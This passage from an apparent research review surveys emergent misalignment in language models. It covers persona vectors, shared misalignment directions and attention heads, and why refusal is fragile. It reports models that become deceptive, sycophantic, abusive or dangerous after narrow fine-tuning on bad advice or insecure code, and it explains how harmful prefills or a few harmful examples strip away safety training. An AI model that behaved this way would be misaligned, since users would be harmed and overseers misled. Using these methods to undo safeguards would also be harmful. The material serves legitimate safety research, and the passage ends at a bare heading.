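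The refusal figures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear, because they are averages over all the test prompts, many of which give a model no reason to refuse. In Ministral, dangerous answers rose by 58 points. If refusals had fallen by 58 points on dangerous requests and stayed the same on the other seven sets of prompts, the average would have fallen by only about 7 points, close to the measured 6.3. The small average change is therefore consistent with a large drop in refusals of dangerous requests.

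Refusals and dangerous answers can also rise together. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, dangerous answers rose by 8 to 10 points while average refusal rose by 2.5 to 3.8 points. A model can answer safely without refusing, by discussing a dangerous subject in general terms. Fine-tuning may have replaced some of these safe answers with dangerous ones and made refusals more common on other prompts.

A smaller experiment supports the view that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and found clearly misaligned answers to harmless questions. They saw no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a set of requests a model should refuse. EMERGE includes some prompts from the same set, and there the average Δ for dangerous content was 0.226. The difference could come from the models or the training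 data, so refusal of harmful requests may survive emergent misalignment in some cases but not others.

Qwen3.8-27B's overall misalignment rate barely changed, going from 13.5 to 13.7 percent, even though the training ran normally and the resulting weight changes were active during the test. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's unusual design limited the effect. They trained small add-on matrices that modify only parts of each layer, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers those matrices don't reach the component that combines information from different tokens.

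Another reason not to count Qwen3.8-27B as evidence of resistance to side effects is that the datasets meant to teach hallucination and sycophancy didn't increase those traits in this model either, at least on the 23 and 71 test prompts about subjects outside the training data. In Ministral, the same datasets gave a Δ of 0.995 for hallucination and 0.675 for sycophancy. If the intended trait doesn't carry over to new subjects, the experiment can't show which unintended traits would have come with it.

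### One pattern of severity

Domingues and colleagues counted the patterns using a table with a row for each of the 104 fine-tuned models and a column for each behavior. In the largest pattern, which accounts for 77.5 percent of the variation, all eight behaviors rise together. The table's effective dimension is 1.63, compared with about 7.4 for shuffled tables. It is 1.67 without the headroom adjustment, so the adjustment didn't create the pattern.

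The effective dimension is lower than the figure of about five from the steering experiment by Ong and colleagues, but the two numbers measure different things. Before counting, Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile from its eight rows, which removed the average differences between datasets and left mainly the differences between models trained on the same data. The result may therefore be weaker support than it looks for the claim that a few patterns account for most changes.

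The effective dimension of 1.63 therefore mostly reflects differences in how badly each model is affected. A model that becomes more abusive than others after the same training usually also becomes more discriminatory and hallucinates more. Ministral scores high on nearly every behavior and Qwen3.8-27B scores low on all of them, which is enough to produce a large shared pattern. The result doesn't show that different datasets change the same behaviors. Testing that would require keeping the differences between datasets in the table.

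Some of the pattern also comes from the choice of behaviors. All eight are forms of misalignment, and for four of them a refusal counts as a good outcome. A model that becomes generally worse will therefore tend to score higher on all eight. The list contains no neutral behaviors, such as formality or answer length, so it can't show whether the pattern extends beyond bad behavior.

A general loss of ability could also produce a shared pattern, since a model that knows less will hallucinate more and may resist false suggestions less. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, which may explain some of its rise. But across all the fine-tuned models, changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination, deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The strongest correlation was −0.27, for hallucination.

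The second-largest pattern accounts for 9.8 percent of the variation and is mostly deception. The third accounts for 4.1 percent and is mostly help with weapons of mass destruction. Neither sycophancy nor dangerous content dominates a pattern of its own.

Even with such a strong shared pattern, models with the same overall misalignment rate can differ considerably in specific behaviors. Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found the behavior on which each pair differed most, and the median difference was 0.28. Repeated measurements of the same model with different samples of prompts differed by only 0.07. Deception showed the largest difference in 63 percent of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20.

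The average rate across the eight models was zero for two datasets, insecure code and wrong math. Yet the insecure code raised discrimination (Δ = 0.18), and the wrong math raised deception (Δ = 0.31). Researchers at OpenAI had already noticed in 2025 that the kind of misbehavior depends on the data. Their models sought control and violated privacy after training on insecure code, but gave directly harmful recommendations after training on bad advice.

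### Judges, cutoffs and odd data

The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers in several ways. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 42.0 percent if an alignment score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.9 percent if it did not, so the judge must have given exactly 30 to about 15 percent of the answers. For another set of answers, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent, depending on the judge and the cutoff.

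Averaging the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, solves the cutoff problem. With this method, the legal model's rate was 32.7 percent under either rule. EMERGE also uses this method, and its ranking of the eight models hardly changed across 15 combinations of cutoffs. Its two judges also ranked the models in the same order. But these checks don't show whether the ranking of behaviors is as stable.

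The wording of the judge's instructions may also raise the rate, because the standard version tells the judge that the person asking is worried the model might be harmful. Gupta and colleagues point out that such leading phrases could bias the scores.

They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce low rates of misalignment. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. After training on questions and answers about manure, stool samples and similar subjects, the rate was 4.5 percent. Another group had reported 4.0 percent after training on insecure code. A rate of a few percent may therefore mean that unusual data disrupted the model, rather than that the model learned from bad examples.

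*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. EMERGE's matched controls changed much less, so good answers don't always have this effect.

Measured misalignment also depends on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the original questions almost always revealed more misalignment than other sets did. The harmful training also affected answers to some questions much more than others. A simple formula, using the model's internal activity as it read each question before this training, explained 20 to 50 percent of the variance in how harmless the answers were afterward. The formula worked with activity from either the base model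 or the chat model, so post-training can't be the only reason some questions were more affected.

### Answer format and length

Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Craig Dickson that found that the misalignment rate depends heavily on the format of the answer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the original eight questions. When 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0 percent when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which is text inside program code. With the same prompt and 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3 percent.

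The subject of a question can have the same effect as its format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A behavior that looks unaffected by fine-tuning may therefore have changed, but only in situations that resemble the training data. EMERGE removes prompts that share a subject with the training data, so it could miss such changes.

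Answer length can mislead researchers too. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. This suggested that a little safe data could give a model lasting resistance to misalignment.

The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones, and this difference largely explained the apparent resistance. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, but saw similar trends with medical advice.

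Even with a matched control, the good and bad training answers can differ in length, so some of the apparent effect of bad advice could come from that difference. Domingues and colleagues did not score response length or hedging, so either could have changed more than the eight behaviors they measured.

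## Internal directions found after narrow fine-tuning

Two fine-tuned models can get the same misalignment score even if training changed their internals differently. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice share an internal direction that controls much of their bad behavior, but this sharing depends on the format of the training data. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves clear internal traces of the subject the model was trained on.

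### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find a direction for any character trait from a written description of it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, use the same method, which has four steps:

1. A language model answers questions that invite the trait, first under system prompts that ask for the trait and then under prompts that ask for its opposite.
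2. A judge model discards answers that don't show what the prompt asked for.
3. The researchers run the chat model on the remaining answers and average the residual stream over all the tokens in each set.
4. At each layer, they subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

To measure how fine-tuning affects a trait, Chen and colleagues compared the average residual stream on the same questions before and after training. The shift is the distance it moved along the persona vector v:

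shift = ⟨mean(h after) − mean(h before), v⟩ / ‖v‖

The experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on many datasets. Some datasets contained explicit examples of evil, sycophancy or hallucination, while others contained only mistakes in subjects such as medicine and math. The shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed that trait. But it also correlated with how strongly the model showed the other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86.

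This overlap is clearest after training on wrong solutions to grade-school math problems, which made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination, even though the solutions contained no threats or flattery. The rise in sycophancy fits the hypothesis, but the rise in evil suggests a general change for the worse. The main experiments covered only these three undesirable traits, so they can't show whether hedging or elaboration also changed.

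Steering provides causal evidence that the vectors affect the traits, which the correlations alone don't. Subtracting a vector from a fine-tuned model reduced the trait but also somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Preventative steering, which adds the vector during training and removes it afterward, kept the model from acquiring much of the trait and did little damage to its general knowledge. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that steering at a single layer doesn't always prevent a trait.

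Persona vectors can also predict a dataset's effect before training. Chen and colleagues measured how much farther the training answers lay along a trait's vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. Training on real conversations where this difference was large increased the trait more than training on randomly chosen conversations. This held even after a language model filtered out answers that openly showed the trait.

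### A shared direction for bad advice

In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on different datasets produces the same internal direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tuned model, they computed the direction as the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf's review, the directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

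Adding one of these directions to the original chat model made it misaligned. Removing one from every layer of a fine-tuned model cut misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent, and removing it from layer 24 alone cut them to 4 percent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with different settings reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent. This is strong causal evidence of a shared direction, but every model in the test started from the same chat model.

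Directions computed this way could also look alike because misaligned answers tend to have similar content. Nadaf therefore compared how training shifted the residual stream in three published models of this kind. The shifts had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for shifts caused by random weight changes of a matching form.

The sharing is weaker when the training data include code. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed misalignment directions for fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B:

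| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

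In the code version of a taste, for example, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite kind of music, and the function returns out-of-tune recorder solos. This change of format also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent across the models and datasets tested. Format therefore affects both the direction and the size of the effect, even when the content stays the same.

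Removing a direction found in a model trained on one dataset can even increase misalignment in a model trained on another. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. Removing random directions would show whether this increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

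Li and colleagues also examined why fine-tuning changes a model's answers to some prompts much more than to others. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original chat model's residual stream. The farther away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because the researchers first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination.

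A system prompt telling a model to be evil didn't produce this pattern consistently. The correlations for four models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. Prompts and fine-tuning can therefore both make a model behave badly, but they most strongly affect its answers to different questions.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts the residual stream in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. At the last token, the shifts were more alike when the model had represented the prompts similarly before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that narrow fine-tuning mainly affects prompts whose internal representations resemble those of the training data.

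Rao and colleagues report only limited evidence for a consistent internal signature of emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) finds that misalignment occupies only a few dimensions in models that process images as well as text, but those dimensions could differ from model to model.

### A search before fine-tuning

Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from models that were already misaligned, so it may not have been important before fine-tuning. Nadaf looked for a similar structure in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same answer under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Only the description of the speaker differed, so it had to cause the difference in the residual stream.

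Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions for each. On a scale where identical sets score 1, the sets for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. Directions for formal and casual style overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801, so this sharing isn't unique to reckless characters. The style directions and the reckless-character directions were mostly separate, with an overlap of 0.182.

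The reckless-character directions had a large causal effect. When Nadaf removed them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the reckless-character directions to the original model produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers, while adding a random vector produced none.

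These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.565 with the Assistant Axis from the role-play experiments. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment after removing the part of each direction that lay along the axis. Misaligned answers still fell to zero, so the effect doesn't depend on that part.

However, removing the directions also kept the model from learning the bad advice. The intervention may have blocked the model's ability to represent any bad character, or to learn from the data at all. Removing the directions after the model was already misaligned eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment.

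In the same model, Nadaf measured whether the first training step on various texts would favor misaligned answers over aligned ones. A step on ordinary conversations pointed slightly more in that direction (cosine similarity 0.023) than one on insecure code (0.019), while a random step had almost no such tendency. This suggests that many kinds of training push the model slightly in the same direction, as the hypothesis predicts. Nadaf doesn't identify what these steps have in common, and they don't reliably predict which model will end up misaligned.

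### OpenAI's persona features

Instead of looking for one direction, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched GPT-4o for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The team, from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. The search had three stages:

1. The researchers compared feature activity before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned behavior.
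2. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.

The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones in the main comparison. It rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though measured misalignment was still zero.

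Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for satire and sarcastic fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of active features. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. The ten features point in more similar directions than random features do, but they aren't interchangeable. This fits Domingues and colleagues' finding that models with the same overall misalignment rate differed in behavior.

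Fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment without undoing safety training. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never taught to refuse harmful requests, and it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. That version was still a post-trained assistant, however, so other parts of post-training could still play a role.

The search could not have found a general sensitivity to hedging or elaboration, because its last stage kept only features that caused misalignment when used for steering. That stage would have removed a feature for longer answers, however much the feature's activity had increased.

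### Narrow and general solutions

*Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, investigated why a model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes broadly misaligned instead of giving bad advice only about medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned with only a sixth of the examples bad. With fewer bad examples, it learned neither the bad medical advice nor the broader misalignment well.

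To force a narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL

The KL divergence here measures how much the fine-tuned model's token probabilities differ from the original model's on questions outside medicine, and the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model can therefore learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more generally, but ordinary training doesn't produce this result.

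The researchers compared the two solutions by their efficiency, meaning how well they fit the training data for a given size of weight change. The general solution fit the bad medical advice better and usually needed a smaller change. To test stability, they mixed the learned weights x with noise y at right angles to them:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε at 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8 times the original weights plus 0.6 times the noise. The narrow solution's fit worsened faster than the general solution's at every noise level. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the general solution. These are causal tests of how training behaves, but the main comparison covers one dataset and one 48-layer model.

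A commenter on the work pointed out that training with an extra penalty should fit the medical examples less well, so some of the gap in efficiency is unsurprising. This doesn't directly explain why noise damages the narrow solution more.

The general solution also changed the model's token probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction with an unusually large effect on the model's output. Of their results, this comes closest to the idea of a dominant direction, but they didn't compare the misalignment direction with directions for refusal, sycophancy or hedging.

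The amount of data can matter as much as the penalty. Repeated training on about four different examples could also produce a narrow solution with the smallest weight changes tested, as could 15 to 25 examples with larger weight changes. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases their misaligned answers were all in Mandarin.

### Shared attention heads

Models could share a direction but use different internal components to produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one head at a time from each fine-tuned version into the original chat model and measured how far this moved the residual stream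 toward the misalignment direction.

Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. With 368 heads to choose from, unrelated rankings would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing even one. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
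|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The intervention shows that these heads help cause the misalignment. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned versions. Copying their outputs from one version to another recovered an average of 59 to 119 percent of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

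The evidence comes from only nine test prompts, one small model and three advice datasets. Earlier work also found similar directions for these datasets. The same heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning, because some heads have more influence on the layer where the researchers measured the direction. Ranking the heads after harmless fine-tuning would test that explanation.

### What defensive training changes

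Preventative steering is another way to test whether bad traits share a direction. If evil and sycophancy were mostly the same internally, adding a sycophancy vector during training should help protect a model from becoming evil. Grant and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that openly expressed evil. Without an added vector, the model's average evil score after training was 91.7 out of 100. Adding the evil vector lowered it to 33.3, about 36 percent of the original score. A sycophancy vector of the same length left 95 percent of the original score, and a random vector left 98 percent.

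Evil and sycophancy can therefore be largely separate, even though mistaken math answers increased both. Inoculation prompting gave a less clear result. When the training prompts asked for sycophancy, the evil score averaged 66 percent of its level without the defense. Scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0, so some requests for sycophancy also protected strongly against evil.

Grant and colleagues also examined the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the model. Without preventative steering or inoculation prompting, the gradient pushed the residual stream farther along the evil vector. Preventative steering reversed that push, and inoculation prompting brought it close to zero. When the researchers forced the push toward the evil vector, the model acquired more of the trait, and when they forced it the other way, the model acquired less. But removing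 the push entirely only weakened the protection from preventative steering and left the protection from inoculation prompting intact. Movement along the evil vector therefore contributes to the trait but can't fully explain it.

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting, which were meant to block the bad trait, also affected harmless learning. In one test, the evil training answers were all in capital letters. After training, the undefended model wrote 99.4 percent of its letters in capitals, compared with 50.8 percent with preventative steering and 54.8 percent with inoculation prompting.

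*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares preventative steering with three other defenses. Mixing ordinary instruction examples into the training data worked best overall when the researchers chose examples that aligned models predicted much better or much worse than misaligned models did.

### Traces of the training subject

Studies that start from bad answers are likely to find directions related to bad behavior. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead started with text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the residual stream on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at each position for each of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned false facts, a secret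 word or a preference for cats, and six had become misaligned after training on bad advice.

The average difference showed what the training was about. In a model trained on risky financial advice, it pointed toward words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the residual stream and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. A language model given these results and allowed up to five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent when it had 50 questions but not the results.

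The differences varied between fine-tunes and revealed their subjects, such as cats, cakes or finance. They should have looked alike and revealed little about these subjects if every fine-tune mainly shifted the same assistant behaviors. Traces of the subjects were detectable even when comparing the original base model with the fine-tuned chat model, although that comparison also includes all the changes from post-training. This is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning does more than change a few assistant behaviors.

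The traces probably reflect overfitting to a single subject. Removing them made the models worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces, and adding two for every training example nearly eliminated their effect on steering. The added text also made some models learn the intended false facts less well. Training on varied conversations left few traces or none, so the result may not apply to broader fine-tuning.

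The traces are also compatible with a smaller shared change in behavior. Minder and colleagues took their measurements on the opening tokens of web pages, but changes in refusal or sycophancy might appear only when the model answers a user. To better test whether different fine-tunes also move the same assistant behaviors, one could compare the residual stream on ordinary chat questions after subtracting the part related to the training subject.

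## Explanations for why these behaviors would be sensitive

Refusal often changes under steering and harmless fine-tuning, though other behaviors sometimes change more. There are five possible explanations. Thin margins explain why some refusals change and others don't. Shared tokens have the best causal evidence, but only in fine-tuning. The idea that post-training selects a character the base model had already learned accounts most naturally for refusal, hedging and elaboration together, but it is the hardest to refute.

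### Thin margins

A model usually either refuses a request or answers it. If the two outcomes are about equally likely, even a small internal change can have a visible effect. The arithmetic uses log-odds, where p is the probability of refusal:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a perturbation lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2 on every request. If the model refused a request 50 percent of the time, the log-odds fall from 0 to −2, and the refusal rate drops to 12 percent. If it refused a request 99.9 percent of the time, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.9, and the refusal rate drops only to 99.3 percent.

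*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a general rule for small changes to a model's token scores. The effect on the chance of an acceptable answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that chance before the change. This factor is 0.25 at 50 percent and about 0.001 at 99.9 percent, so the same small change in scores has about 250 times as much effect at 50 percent.

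An average refusal rate doesn't show how close a model is to deciding the other way on each request. Suppose two models each refuse 90 percent of the requests in a test. The first refuses every request 90 percent of the time, so lowering its log-odds of refusal by 2 cuts its rate to 55 percent. The second almost always refuses nine out of ten requests and almost never refuses the rest, so the same change barely affects its rate.

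Thin margins are consistent with the safety audit in which steering usually affected jailbreaks more than plain harmful requests. The JSON vector's effect is harder to explain this way. If every request had started with a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful answer, the log-odds of a harmful answer would have had to rise by almost 5 for that chance to reach 11.5 percent. Either the vector had a large effect, or some requests had much thinner margins than others.

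Evidence from reasoning models suggests that the choice between refusing and complying is not close for most prompts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, sampled 32 answers to each prompt from four models, with written reasoning on and again with it off. The majority outcome, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. The harmful prompts came from difficult tests, because the models did almost perfectly on the standard ones. Where the outcome changed, three models mostly became more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B mostly refused more.

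A change that preserves the meaning of a prompt can still weaken refusal. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) studied systems that convert a prompt into a shorter internal representation to save computation. The compressed prompts kept their content, but models from several families refused less often. Compression weakened activity along the refusal direction, and a steering method restored refusals to nearly their original rate. This fits the thin-margin explanation if the loss of activity was small, but compression may instead have removed an unusually large part of the refusal signal.

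Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by converting the changes in many yes-or-no behaviors into log-odds. If thin margins were the whole explanation, refusal would shift no farther on that scale than, say, the use of bulleted lists. A larger shift would show that refusal is sensitive for some other reason.

Thin margins also can't explain why released models give in to "Are you sure?" more often than base models do, because post-training widened the gap between the models' top two answers.

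### Shallow training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1 percent of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model usually continues such an opening as a refusal. When the researchers made base models start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent in Gemma-7B. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

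To test whether training does this, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and compared the chat and base models at every token of it:

difference at token k = KL(chat model's next-token probabilities ‖ base model's)

Both models receive the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, then predict token k. Their predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Some of this decline could occur under any kind of training, because later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, and two models will tend to agree on them.

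The interventions give stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer to chat models, and the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 percent as they supplied more tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed the opening tokens of its answers more than later ones, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six training steps. Penalizing large changes to the opening tokens made the increase in harmful answers from such training smaller.

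The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has little chance to correct how it would continue one. Adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust.

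Later work shows that how far into a response safety training has an effect depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with a staged training schedule. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reported that a model trained to reason about safety differed strongly from its earlier version throughout its responses to safety prompts, but changed little on general prompts.

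Models can also detect harm late in an answer and still keep writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserts them partway through a response, and reads the model's internal activity there. That activity indicates whether the text is harmful much more clearly than activity at the response's own tokens, and the signal strengthens as the harmful text gets longer. Shallow training may therefore affect how a model responds to harm more than whether it detects it.

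In reasoning models, whether the model will refuse is largely predictable even before its opening words. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, using the internal activity at the first token of the written reasoning. It achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the token itself predicted refusal little better than chance. The signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt. A perturbation could therefore change the outcome at that point without first changing a phrase such as "I cannot".

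Researchers could test the shallow-training explanation directly by adding a humor or formality vector only while a model writes the first few tokens of its answer. If the explanation is right, this should weaken refusal almost as much as adding the vector throughout the answer, and it should weaken refusal less in models with deeper safety training.

### Little data

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the effects of post-training therefore weaken first when a model learns something new.

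In their argument, a language model is a program for compressing text. If the model gives the next token a probability of p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 2 bits for 0.25. Training to predict text is therefore the same as training to compress it. A model with limited capacity can save more bits by compressing a large dataset well than a small one, so training on new data should do more damage to what the model learned from the small dataset than to what it learned from the large one.

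Suppose the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, and l is the amount of new data relative to the alignment data. The main theorem states that, up to a constant factor:

rate of loss on alignment data ≈ k × rate of loss on pretraining data

Both rates are measured as l increases. When k is 1,000, the model gets worse at compressing the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast. Ji, Wang and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring farther.

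The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the datasets are independent and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few common responses account for much of the data. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation.

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together. Its predictions are then averages weighted by the size of each dataset:

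p = Σ(sizeᵢ × pᵢ) / Σ sizeᵢ

If a model were trained on a million pretraining responses to harmful requests, 10 percent of them refusals, and 10,000 safety examples that were all refusals, the formula would give a combined refusal rate of 10.9 percent. Real safety training can raise refusal close to 100 percent, partly because developers do it after pretraining, and the theorem doesn't account for the order of training. Under the theorem, new data also make the model worse on both older datasets, which isn't the same as moving it back toward pretraining.

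Ji, Wang and colleagues' experiments train models in sequence. In one, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

In another experiment, models first learned from 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples, then from 100 to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models given more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, a higher score can drop more, and the second set of examples taught the opposite behavior, so the results provide little evidence about unrelated fine-tuning.

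Huang and colleagues ran a better test of unrelated data by training models on safe answers and then on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Models trained on repetitive safety examples lost safety faster than models trained on varied ones, even when both started equally safe. The variety of the examples therefore matters as well as their number. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly links the loss of alignment to individual training examples that differ sharply from what the aligned model would predict.

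Bad behavior can be as temporary as good behavior. When Huang and colleagues trained misaligned models on harmless answers, misalignment fell within a few steps. But models whose scores had returned to their starting level had not fully returned to their original internal state. Among these models, those that had received more of the training that first taught the behavior relearned it faster.

If these behaviors were sensitive mainly because the model learned them from little data, fine-tuning should usually move the model toward the behavior of its base version. Many losses of refusal fit this prediction, but the increases in refusal after some training in other languages do not, and neither does the greater tendency to give in to objections after some preference training. The argument doesn't directly cover steering, which changes no weights.

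### Inherited characters

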